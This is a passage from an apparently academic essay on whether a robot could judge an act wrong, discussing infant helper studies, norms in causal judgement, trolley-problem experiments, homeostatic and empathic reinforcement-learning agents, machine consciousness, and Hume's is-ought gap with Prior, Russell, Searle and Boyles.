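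Critics suggested that the babies preferred the Helper simply because they liked the Climber's bouncing, which accompanied it. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared bouncing with social cues and argued that the preference depended on whether the Climber gazed towards its goal. If so, the babies were responding to helping rather than to lively movement.

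The more serious difficulty is replication. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on their procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories, then ran a test led by Kelsey Lucca with 567 infants from 37 laboratories, and about 49% chose the helper.

In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) acknowledge these failures but cite meta-analyses that still find an overall preference for helpful characters across many studies. In their first experiment, 11-month-olds looked longer at a puppet that always returned a ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet acted out of character in one of five events, the preference became unreliable or disappeared.

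The ManyBabies result should carry a lot of weight because the study was large and its researchers fixed their methods in advance. The meta-analyses combine different scenes and measures, and small studies are more likely to be published if their results are positive. Infants may well have some preference for helpers, but the hill experiment no longer provides good evidence of it.

Even if infants firmly preferred one puppet, looking longer at it would not show that they judged the other to have acted wrongly. Woo and colleagues also allow that infants' evaluations may come from evolution as well as experience, in which case a baby starts with something like the robot's preset weight on fear.

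### Whether causal facts are free of norms

The robot's report that the attacker hurt the victim, which has so far counted as a plain fact, is a causal claim even though it does not contain the word "cause". Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, recall the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that verbs such as "push" and "hurt" already express causal concepts. If people's causal judgements depend on their moral views, some of the facts the robot reports may also depend on norms.

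There is good evidence that moral judgments affect causal judgments. In a well-known experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, as both often do. The rules allow assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Later the receptionist needs a pen and finds none. *The good, the bad, and the timely* recounts that participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) describes this as a reversal of the familiar direction, in which people first decide who caused a harm and then whom to condemn.

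One explanation, proposed by Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, is that people prefer to imagine worlds more normal than the actual one. After a fire, they imagine that the arsonist never lit the match, not that the air contained no oxygen. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* sets out the proposal as two conditions that something must meet for people to count it as a cause. There must be an alternative world in which its absence would have prevented the outcome, and that world must be more normal than the actual one.

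In the pen case, the problem would not have arisen if either person had left a pen behind. The professor stands out as the cause because leaving a pen would have meant following the rule, which makes that alternative more normal than what happened. The assistant was doing nothing wrong, so a world in which the assistant leaves a pen is no more normal than the actual one.

Several results favour the view that normality affects causal judgement itself over the rival explanation that people hear "caused" as "is morally responsible for". *Causation and norms of proper functioning* reports that people also treat an inanimate object as more of a cause when it malfunctions, even though it is not morally responsible for anything. It also reports that drawing attention to particular alternatives, without mentioning morality, changes causal judgements in the same way. *Expectations affect physical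 causation judgments* extends the research to physical events, where there is nobody to blame.

However, they concern causal selection, the choice of one factor among several as "the" cause. *Plural Causes* (2026) treats normality and knowledge of the causal structure as the two main drivers of that choice. The causal structure can be free of norms. For example, whatever the rules are, it is true that the pens would have lasted if the assistant had taken none, and that the victim would not have cried out if the fist had stopped short.

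The robot must also select the right cause if it is to attach a low value to the right person. Suppose one person in a household hits another whenever the other answers back, and that blows are common there but answering back is rare. If the robot measured normality by frequency alone, it could pick out the victim's remark as the cause of the victim's cry. To pick out the blow, it needs a standard that counts hitting as abnormal however often it happens. Which standard the neighbours use is a fact the robot could learn, but whether that standard is right is a moral question.

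### Whether muscular force matters

The dispute over what should count has been sharpest over the runaway trolley, which is about to kill five people. Most people accept turning it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but most reject pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it.

Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) varied the footbridge case to find out which physical details affected people's approval. When the agent pushed the man by hand, 31% approved, and when the agent used a pole, 33% did. When the agent dropped him through a trapdoor by pressing a switch, 59% approved if the agent stood beside him and 63% if the agent was far away. Approval therefore depended on personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles supplied the force that struck the victim, and little on touch or distance. In further experiments, the effect of personal force depended on whether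 the agent intended the harm as a means. Iliev and colleagues are less sure that touch is unimportant, because people may treat a pole as part of the pusher, much as they treat a shoe as part of someone who kicks.

Greene takes such findings to show that people object more to pushing partly because it involves muscular force. Greene argues that whether muscles or a switch supply the force makes no moral difference, so to that extent their stronger objection gives little reason to think that pushing is worse. Greene asks readers to imagine a friend calling from the tracks for advice on whether to kill one person to save five. It would be absurd to answer that it depends on whether the friend would push or use a switch.

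The argument is part of a larger one based on Greene's dual-process theory, which *Minimal Virtues in Ethical Cognition* quotes. In this theory, automatic emotional responses tend to produce judgements about rights and duties, while controlled thinking tends to produce judgements that favour the greater good. Greene thinks that if the automatic responses track irrelevant details, moral theories built on them lose support.

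The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Berker was answering an earlier version of the argument, which contrasted "personal" with "impersonal" harm, but the objection applies equally to muscular force. The claim that a factor is morally irrelevant is itself a normative judgement, and people reach it by reflecting on cases, not by measuring brains or counting answers. Once they have made that judgement, Berker argues, the scientific results add nothing to the argument.

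Someone who thought that muscular force mattered morally could accept every percentage in Greene's experiments and conclude that people are good at detecting a real moral difference. The data do not favour either this reading or the reading that people are responding to something morally irrelevant.

Greene later accepted that the argument needs a normative premise but denied that this makes the science useless. Suppose researchers find that juries treat defendants differently according to race. Everyone already agrees that juries should not do this, so the finding is the new information, and it gives a reason to distrust the verdicts. Kupfer and colleagues report a real example of such bias. People given identical information attributed more intention and blame to members of a political or racial outgroup than to members of their own group.

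Greene is right about this. Few people could have worked out by reflection that a pole would matter as much as a pair of hands and that distance would hardly matter, and someone who learns it may reasonably lose confidence in an intuition. But Berker is right about where the irrelevance comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a view on which psychology can expose unreliable moral judgements as one might expose a faulty scientific instrument. The comparison is limited because people have to use other moral judgements to check a moral intuition, whereas an engineer can check a suspect thermometer against a better one.

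Greene's conclusion is also limited in scope. About four in ten people still disapproved when the agent used a switch to drop the man, so much of the objection to killing him remains even if we discount muscular force. Force can also matter as evidence, even if it does not matter in itself. A hard punch may show that the attacker was determined to hurt someone, although an observer who already knew this would not need the force as evidence.

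Suppose an attacker in the robot's room presses a button to close a powered door on the victim's hand, causing as much pain as a punch. A robot trained on human reactions might well treat this as less bad than the punch. With more recordings, it could estimate the size of the difference more accurately, but it could not learn from them whether the two acts should be judged differently.

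## Giving a robot something at stake: drives, pain and empathy

A robot could learn from recordings alone how much people mind a punch or a crushed hand, without either mattering to it. Some researchers think nothing could matter to a robot until it has a body that can fail, such as the body with its own needs in the design by Balkenius and colleagues. The hope is that a robot could start from what is bad for itself, come to treat what is bad for others similarly, and eventually judge that an attacker acted wrongly.

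### Reward as the meeting of a need

Living things keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process known as homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use homeostasis to explain where rewards come from. They point out that theories of learning can be circular, with animals seeking rewards and rewards defined as whatever animals seek. To avoid this, they define a reward by what it does for the body.

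In their model, every regulated quantity has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive is its overall distance from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the list of current levels, hᵢ is the level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and the numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

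r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only need and n and m are both 1. If the set point is 10 and the energy level is 6, the drive is 4. A meal that raises the level to 9 cuts the drive to 1, so its reward is 3. A second meal of the same size raises the level to 12 and the drive to 2, so its reward is −1, and the animal learns not to overeat.

Other values of n and m make the model more lifelike. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the distance. Three units of food then give a reward of 15 to an animal at level 6 and 9 to an animal at level 7, so the hungrier animal gets more reward from the same food. A second unmet need also reduces the reward for meeting the first. Keramati and Gutkin give the example that people don't play chess when they are hungry.

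They prove that if an agent discounts the future, counting later rewards for less, it collects the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to its set points over time. Without discounting, only the starting and final levels would affect the total, so the agent would lose no reward by nearly starving in between.

Such an agent can also learn to act before anything goes wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after the same signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the animals had learned to warm themselves at the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response. A robot would need this kind of foresight to block a blow instead of reacting to the cry.

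### Whether the set point is the robot's own

Defenders of the enactive view of mind go further and hold that living systems have norms of their own. On this view, a bacterium that drifts away from its food is doing badly by a standard that nobody gave it, because it will die unless it feeds. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) cites Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) for one of several accounts on which even bacteria are agents, because goals or norms direct their behaviour.

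It is less clear that a robot has norms of its own, because its designers choose its set points. They could tell it to recharge at 20% or at 50%, but they can't make its motors run on an empty battery. For this reason, Yoshida and Man (2024) say in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* that the quantities a body regulates are not arbitrary. They call a body vulnerable if the agent becomes less able to look after it as it fails. Here they draw on a 2019 paper about feeling machines by Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio.

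Nobody chose an animal's set points, but they may be only a by-product of survival. Keramati and Gutkin treat them as "free parameters of an evolutionary process". They also discuss a rival theory in which the body stores no target, and a stable level is the point where opposing processes balance. They reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. This is awkward for the enactive view, because the water level in a lake also settles where inflow balances outflow, yet nothing is good or bad for a lake. An enactivist could answer that a bacterium has to keep working to stay alive, whereas a lake persists without doing anything.

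That answer seems reasonable if it means that starvation is bad for a bacterium and perhaps that a flat battery is bad for a robot. But it establishes very little about what anyone should do. Warm, dirty water may be good for the bacterium that causes cholera, but that gives nobody a reason to provide it. Keramati and Gutkin call their theory normative because it identifies the best behaviour for an animal whose aim is stability, and they adopt that aim as "the basic axiom".

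### Knowing about a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man tested what makes one needy agent help another. Their first simulated world copies an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the Possessor, has the food and at each step can eat or pass food to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the run ends.

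The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One sensed only its own energy. Another also observed the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. A third could not observe the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive formed part of its own, which they call affective empathy:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth version had both kinds of empathy.

In this world, an agent has a drive of about 3 when its energy is low and about 0.05 when it is high. When the Partner has low energy and the Possessor has high energy, a Possessor without affective empathy still has a drive of 0.05. With affective empathy, its drive is about 1.55. If its own energy stays high while it feeds the Partner, its drive falls to about 0.08, giving it a reward of nearly 1.5.

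The two versions with affective empathy kept both agents running for much longer than the two without it, which rarely passed food. The Possessor that shared the Partner's drive but could not observe its energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The Possessor with both kinds of empathy passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it.

The Possessor with only cognitive empathy was given the Partner's exact energy level at every step but did not use it. Better sensors would not have helped, because its reward did not depend on the Partner. This result was almost certain in this first world, since eating is always the best choice for a Possessor rewarded only for its own energy.

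The last of their three worlds is a fairer test. Two agents move around an open field, and hunger or an accident can immobilise either of them until the other brings food. It is the only one of the three in which a failing body makes self-care harder, and both agents would gain from a habit of rescuing each other. The agents still helped only when they shared each other's drives. A cleverer learner might discover that it benefits from helping an agent that will return the favour, but it too would need a motive, namely its interest in the favour.

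In these experiments the simulator supplied each agent's energy level directly. In the follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the Possessor saw only an outward expression of the Partner's state, made up of five numbers. It learned from its own states which expressions go with which energy levels, then used this to infer the Partner's energy level. In a world where the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, Possessors that only observed the Partner kept both agents alive for about 300 to 370 steps on average. Possessors that shared the inferred need, whether or not they also observed the Partner, kept both alive for about 2,100 to 2,800.

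Even when the Possessor had learned nothing about expressions and guessed the Partner's need from a random formula, sharing that guessed need kept both agents alive for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. They did worse when the Possessor had good information about the need but no motive to act on it. The researchers did not expect this result and did not find it in the simpler food-sharing world, so it may depend on details of the corridor.

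The method also assumes that both agents express the same state in the same way. A robot that blinks a light when its battery is low could not learn from its own case what a human cry means.

### Rescue and artificial pain

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have used similar ideas in rescue experiments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on the story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. A simulated agent crosses a grid, earning 1 point for reaching its goal and losing 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats on the way. In some layouts a person is stuck in one, but the agent earns no points for a rescue.

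The agent gets its motive by estimating how well it could do from any position under many randomly generated goals. Being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal, because a stuck agent can't get anywhere. The agent applies the same estimates to the other person's position. If that position improves, the agent's own reward rises by the amount of the improvement multiplied by a weight that the designers choose. In a layout where rescue required a detour, this raised the rescue rate from 0% to 99.8%.

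In another layout, the occupied vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no concern for anyone smashed it and freed the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in the way. Its behaviour almost always matched the moral choice but did not result from moral judgement. When the researchers penalised this agent for damaging its surroundings, its rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

Tong and colleagues describe their method as theory of mind, or reasoning about other people's mental states, which they equate with cognitive empathy. Their result is consistent with the food-sharing experiments, where cognitive empathy produced no help, because Tong's agent includes its estimate of the other person's situation in its own reward, while the observing Possessor did not. Whether the other's condition changes the reward matters more than whether the method is called cognitive empathy.

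*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with something closer to shared feeling. The agent turns from green to red when in distress and learns to connect the colour with the distress. When it later sees another agent turn red, the same artificial neurons fire as during its own distress. This lowers a signal modelled on dopamine, a chemical involved in how brains learn from reward, and the signal recovers when the agent helps.

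Helping delays the agent in reaching its own goal. It gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. The researchers varied how strongly the distress neurons fired. At 95% strength the agent helped in every episode, at 45% it helped in 30% to 60% of episodes, and at 20% or below it almost never helped. At intermediate strengths it helped less often when the other agent was further away.

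The same researchers tested a simple form of artificial pain on two small humanoid Nao robots. A person forcibly bent one robot's arm, and the robot learned to associate the movement with a pain state. When a person then bent the second robot's arm, the first called out "Stop it!" The researchers had fed the second robot's joint signals into the first robot's network, so it did not have to recognise the injury from camera images. The experiment shows that a pain signal can trigger a protest on another's behalf, but calling out was the only way the robot could help.

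### From "bad for you" to "wrong"

If all of this worked in the room where one person hits another, the victim's pain would raise the robot's drive and stopping the attack would lower it, so the robot would have a motive to step in. This is an advance on a robot that can only describe the scene. But the motive is not yet a judgement that the attacker acted wrongly, because the robot's drive would rise in the same way if a child cried in pain when a nurse gave them an injection.

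If the robot shared the needs of everyone affected and looked further ahead, it would judge the nurse's injection good, because the injection spares the child a worse illness. But somebody would still have to choose how much weight each person's needs get. In the food-sharing experiments, the Partner's need counted half as much as the Possessor's own. If a robot gave strangers a weight of 0.5 and its owner a weight of 1, it might let someone rob a stranger to feed its owner. Whether those weights are fair is a moral question that the robot can't answer from its own hunger, so the weights have to come from somewhere else, like the weight on fear in the valence formula. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human empathy can favour relatives and members of one's own group.

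To test whether an empathic agent could be too easy to exploit, they also paired it with an agent that sometimes faked distress when it was safe. In ten trials, the empathic agent carried out 124 useful rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. Faking distress stopped working once the empathic agent also checked whether the other agent's surroundings were dangerous, though the researchers admit that more sophisticated deception would be harder to detect.

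Another of their experiments suggests that shared distress is a poor guide to fairness. In a snow-clearing game, every agent gains 6 points when anyone clears a snowdrift, but the agent that clears it loses 4. Agents with 75% empathy did less of the clearing when their partner had 100%, leaving more of the work to the more empathetic partner.

Whether people help also depends on what they would have to give up. *When Push Comes to Shove* (2020) recounts a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson in which theology students, on their way to give a talk, came across a man who needed medical attention. Of those with time to spare, 63% helped him, compared with 10% of those who were already late. Few people would conclude that being late made it acceptable to walk past. A student can hurry by and still think that stopping would have been right. But if a robot has only a drive to help,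 and that drive is too weak to make it act, nothing in the robot marks its failure to help as a mistake.

*When Push Comes to Shove* argues that bodily evaluations, not conscious reasons, produce most moral actions. In one pair of virtual-reality studies it describes, most participants chose to push a man off a footbridge when they answered a text prompt, but they judged differently when they had to move a joystick or shove a mannequin. If this is right, human moral judgement has more in common with a robot's drives than people tend to think. But the paper explicitly leaves aside whether these bodily evaluations are justified, which is the harder part of explaining how an agent could judge that an act is wrong.

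Zhao and colleagues also supplement empathy with a principle, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress", and give the empathic reward extra weight so that it can override the agent's own task. They take this approach from moral philosophy. The agent's pain helps carry out the principle but was not their reason for choosing it.

### Drives that nobody feels

Another objection is that these machines have nothing at stake because they feel nothing. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it. If the robot is not conscious, it can suffer only in the sense that a lawnmower "suffers" on the wrong fuel. Torrance asks whether people owe such a robot moral concern, not whether it could make moral judgements. But if the lawnmower comparison holds, even the claim that a flat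 battery is bad for the robot means much less than it seemed to.

Semler argues that a machine could be a moral agent without feeling anything. On this account, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why an act is wrong. Semler examines whether any of these abilities requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience, and finds none that does.

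Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, but people can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any particular feeling. A robot that had never felt pain would not know what pain is like, but it could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that this counts against hurting them. It could choose a longer route home to avoid injuring a bystander, and would otherwise take the shorter one. Understanding a wrong also doesn't seem to require sharing the victim's experience, since people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine what its suffering is like.

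The philosopher Carissa Véliz accepts that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, but thinks that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. The octopus example does not rule out her view, because the people in it have felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. Semler wants to shift the burden of proof to those who insist on consciousness, so that they have to explain why knowing about pain is not enough and what a little felt pain would add. That is a fair demand, but their failure to meet it would not prove that an unfeeling robot could understand why hitting is wrong.

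Semler also thinks that an agent could get by on cognitive empathy alone, without sharing anyone's feelings, but Semler's agent also wants other people to be well off. The Possessors with only cognitive empathy in the food-sharing experiments lacked that desire, so the fact that they let their Partners go hungry does not contradict Semler. The shared drive that Yoshida and Man added is a crude version of the desire, and it worked in a small program that presumably felt nothing. Their results therefore support Semler on the narrow question of whether an unfelt state can move an agent to help.

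They do not show that the Possessor made a moral judgement. It had two possible actions and a number that fell when it fed its Partner, whereas Semler requires a moral agent to recognise something as a moral reason and understand why it matters. In one of Semler's examples, an unfeeling agent helps a stranger because it believes that helping is morally right and wants to do what is right. Semler assumes the agent has this belief. A drive that falls whenever a stranger gets help would explain why a robot keeps helping, but the robot could have that drive without any view on whether helping is right.

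## Whether an "ought" can follow from sensor readings

Even if a drive to help is not yet a moral judgement, the robot might reach one by reasoning from what it has seen and heard to the conclusion that the attacker acted wrongly. David Hume raised the classic doubt about such reasoning in a passage of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* starts from the same passage. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and then switch without comment to claims about what ought to be. He wrote that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers should explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

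Later philosophers turned this request for an explanation into a thesis, Hume's Law, which holds that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when it is impossible for them all to be true and the conclusion false, and an argument with this property is valid. In the hitting case, the robot's argument would be:

1. The first person hit the second.
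2. The blow hurt, and the first person meant it to.
3. So the first person ought not to have struck the blow.

Someone could accept both premises and reject the conclusion. That person would be callous, but would not have contradicted themselves. More recordings would only add more premises of the same kind. The argument needs a bridge premise, such as "nobody ought to hurt another person on purpose". (Cohen's claim about principles is different, since it concerns explanation and not valid inference.)

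That premise is too strong, because it also condemns boxers. "Nobody ought to hurt another person on purpose without good reason" is more plausible, but to apply it the robot also needs the premise that the attacker had no good reason. Claims about what counts as a reason are normative, so the robot now has to find two normative premises instead of one.

### Prior's counterexample

In its simple form, Hume's Law is false. The logician Arthur Prior defended a version of it in 1949 but published a set of counterexamples in 1960. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents them as a dilemma. Prior's own example involved tea-drinking in England and the shooting of New Zealanders, but the argument works equally well with a microphone reading.

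Suppose the robot's microphone recorded a cry. It follows that either the microphone recorded a cry or everyone ought to hit their neighbour, because an "either/or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. If this sentence is normative, a plain fact has entailed a normative conclusion, and Hume's Law fails. If it is not normative, consider a room in which the microphone recorded no cry. That fact and the "either/or" sentence together entail that everyone ought to hit their neighbour. This conclusion is normative and neither premise is, so Hume's Law fails in this case too.

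A robot could not learn anything about hitting from the sentence "Either there was a cry or everyone ought to hit their neighbour". If it believes the sentence only because it recorded a cry, it cannot then use the premise that there was no cry. To reach the "ought", it would need a separate reason to believe the sentence, and in a silent room that would have to be a reason to think that everyone ought to hit their neighbour.

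Another counterexample, from George Mavrodes in 1964, is harder to dismiss as a trick. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If so, "the robot cannot reach the attacker" entails "it is not the case that the robot ought to reach the attacker". A sensor reading showing that the robot's wheel is jammed would then be enough to establish that it has no duty to reach the attacker.

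### Hedgehogs and pain

In an answer to Prior first published in 1989, Pigden argues that logic never produces new subject matter. In the first of Prior's arguments, the words about what everyone ought to do are idle, because the argument is still valid if we replace "everyone ought to hit their neighbour" with "everyone is a hedgehog". Pigden proved that any non-logical term that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises is idle in this way. One instance of this result, which Russell quotes, is that "conclusions concerning hedgehogs cannot be logically derived from hedgehog-free premises". Hume's Law, suitably restated, is another.

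A list of pixel values and air pressures contains no statement about pain, so it does not entail that the victim is in pain either. The robot infers pain using a learned model of how people in pain look and sound. There are therefore two deductive gaps, one between the sensor readings and pain and another between pain and the verdict. Few people object when a robot infers pain from sound.

Maitzen, who rejects Hume's Law, asks why anyone should presume a logical barrier between descriptive and moral claims. A reasonable answer, based on Pigden's result, is that logic does not treat morality as a special case.

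Pigden's proof does not cover logical words such as "not", which can appear in a conclusion without appearing in the premises, as when "it rained" entails "it is not the case that it did not rain". Logicians who study obligation often treat "ought" as a logical word too, so Pigden has to deny that their systems are properly logic. Russell finds this too restrictive. Gerhard Schurz allows "ought" to be a logical word and proves that when an "ought" conclusion follows from descriptive premises, whatever comes after "ought" can be replaced without making the argument invalid. For example, "everyone ought to hit their neighbour" could be replaced with "everyone ought to praise their neighbour". But Schurz has to start from an agreed list of normative words, and people who argue about Hume's Law often disagree about what belongs on it.

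### Changing the standards while keeping the facts

Russell's approach does without such a list. It grew out of Restall and Russell's *Barriers to Implication* (2010), which treats Hume's Law as one of a family of similar theses. Russell's later proof covers Hume's Law and four others: claims about particular things never entail a general claim, claims about the past and present never entail one about the future, claims about how things are never entail one about how they must be, and claims without words like "I" and "here" never entail one that depends on such words. For instance, a robot that knows the robot by the door is blocking the exit cannot deduce "I am blocking the exit" unless it also knows that it is the robot by the door.

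The proof uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Some worlds count as ideal, and "X ought to happen" is true if X happens in every ideal world. The proof needs only two worlds: the actual one, in which the blow lands, and one in which the fist stops short. If the only ideal world is the one where the fist stops short, it is true that the attacker ought not to have hit the victim. If the only ideal world is instead the one where the blow lands, that claim is false, even though the blow still landed. Since the premise can be true while the conclusion is false, the premise does not entail the conclusion.

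Russell calls a sentence normative if a change in which worlds are ideal can turn it from true to false. A set of premises is descriptive if no such change can turn it from true to false. The theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal.

This deals with both halves of Prior's dilemma. If there was a cry, "either there was a cry or everyone ought to hit their neighbour" is true whatever the ideals are, so the first argument falls under the exception. In the silent room, the sentence's truth depends on the ideals, so the premises of the second argument were already normative. Mavrodes's argument also falls under the exception, because if the robot reaches the attacker in none of the possible worlds, it cannot do so in all the ideal ones.

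Russell's theorem also explains why no deduction from a recording could settle the disagreement between the robot with the original weight on fear and the one with the reversed weight. Changing the weight is like changing which worlds are ideal, because it leaves every fact about the blow unchanged.

Some philosophers have doubts about this way of stating Hume's Law. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, argues that the law is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This entailment holds in Russell's system, since what happens in every world happens in every ideal one, and Russell's exception is meant to cover such cases. It matters little for a robot, because a duty to do what would happen anyway gives it no guidance. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, object that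 definitions like these interfere with substantive debates about the nature of ethics. For example, someone who thinks that cruelty could not have been ideal may say that Russell's second arrangement of the worlds describes nothing real. That may be so, but even a rule against cruelty that holds necessarily is not a rule of logic.

Pigden makes a similar point about the common view that moral facts depend on non-moral ones, so that two blows alike in every other respect cannot differ in wrongness. If that is right, the non-moral facts about a blow may necessarily make it wrong. But this link would not be a logical truth, so Hume's Law would still hold.

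Pigden also argues that Hume's Law does not support the view that moral claims only express feelings and are neither true nor false. Claims about tomorrow do not follow from claims about yesterday, but nobody concludes from this that claims about tomorrow are neither true nor false.

The comparison with the future seems to help the roboticists. A robot's record of past blows does not entail that the next one will hurt, however many it contains, but the robot predicts that it will and would be foolish not to. *in defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Russell's theorem leaves people who believe in moral facts with abduction, or inferring whatever best explains the evidence. Perhaps a robot could infer in this way that a blow is wrong, much as it infers from a cry that someone is in pain.

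But a robot can detect some errors in its predictions and diagnoses. If it mistakes laughter for a cry of pain, it will expect the second person to back away but see them lean in for more. The robot with the reversed weight on fear gets no such correction, because it expects the same flinching and cries as the other robot and is right every time. The step from pain to wrongness isn't deductive, but neither are other steps that the robot takes safely. The further problem with this step is that later recordings would give the robot no evidence that it had gone wrong.

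### Searle's promise

John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, tried to cross the gap directly. Searle's paper *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) starts from an event that a microphone could record:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
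5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle added further premises, for example that Jones was not acting in a play and that nothing has since cancelled the debt, and argued that none of them was a moral principle. The important step is from 2 to 3. According to Searle, promising is an institution, like chess, that exists only because of its rules. Undertaking an obligation is part of what "promise" means, just as being unable to escape from check is part of what "checkmate" means. Anyone who grants that Jones promised therefore grants that he took on an obligation.

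Critics such as R. M. Hare replied that the norm is hidden in this rule. A visiting anthropologist could report that Jones has promised, meaning only that Jones has done what the locals count as taking on an obligation. It follows only that the local rules require Jones to pay, which is another fact about the locals. To conclude that Jones really ought to pay, the anthropologist would have to endorse the practice, and so accept something like "people ought to keep their promises".

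The critics seem to be right. Suppose the attacker in the robot's room belongs to a gang whose rules oblige members to hit anyone who insults them, and the victim had just insulted him. The rules obliged the attacker to hit the victim, but hardly anyone would infer that he ought to have done so. A supporter of Searle could say that promises create real obligations and gang rules do not, but making that distinction requires a moral view.

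Even if Searle's derivation worked, it would not help the robot much. It applies to acts that depend on an institution, such as promising, and the blow was wrong whether or not the attacker had promised anything.

### Boyles's case against moral machines

Robert James Boyles, a philosopher in Manila, has used Hume's Law to argue against artificial moral agents for more than a decade. The doctoral thesis *Problems on the implementations of artificial moral agents and the singularity* (Boyles, 2015) raised it against top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. Later papers address particular kinds of machine. *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (Boyles, 2024) summarises two of these papers before turning to machines that learn.

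The earliest of these papers, Boyles (2021), is about autonomous weapons. It uses a common description of autonomy as a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, in which decisions and actions are based on the facts that sensors collect. For example, a weapon might detect a person carrying a rifle and conclude that it ought to fire. Boyles argues that if the weapon can complete the cycle only by inferring an evaluative claim from factual ones, its apparent moral judgement has no ethical value.

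Boyles considers two ways the weapon's makers could try to solve this problem. They could give it prescriptions, or commands, but a system of prescriptions may have no ethical worth, and ordinary computer programs are systems of this kind. They could also try to derive the evaluative claim from descriptions, as Searle did, but Boyles agrees with Searle's critics that his derivation relies on an "ought" from the start.

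In 2022 Boyles extended the argument to top-down agents, using a design with two parts. A world model stores facts about the agent's situation and the likely results of its actions, and a utility function ranks the results. Boyles claims that the two parts cannot be connected, because connecting them would mean inferring an "ought" from facts.

This looks like a mistake, because the designers supply the utility function separately and nobody has to derive it from the world model. If the world model contains the fact that blocking the attacker's arm would lead to the least pain, and the designers add the premise that the robot ought to do whatever leads to the least pain, it follows that the robot ought to block the arm. Hume's Law allows this argument because it has a normative premise. Boyles's better objection is that the designers' choice of ethical theory may be arbitrary or circular.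 But this is a doubt about whether they can justify the premise, which the logic of "is" and "ought" doesn't settle. In contrast to Boyles, *Taking Principles Seriously* recommends giving machines independently justified principles so that nobody has to derive an "ought" from observations.

Boyles's 2024 paper on bottom-up agents comes closest to the case of a robot with sensors. Boyles argues that such agents can learn about morality only by gathering data from their surroundings, that all these data are factual, and that evaluative claims do not follow from factual ones.

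Boyles illustrates the problem with a proposal to build machines that combine the ethical views of a whole society. Seth Baum pointed out in 2020 that this requires decisions about whose views to include, such as those of children, animals or psychopaths, and about how to measure them and add them up. If bacteria count, their numbers alone could outweigh everyone else's interests. Boyles argues that a bottom-up agent could not make these decisions for itself, since each needs an evaluative judgement and the agent has only facts. If it simply adopted the customs around it, it would learn what people do and not what they ought to do. If it came across several ethical theories, it would have no basis for preferring, say, Confucian ethics to utilitarianism.

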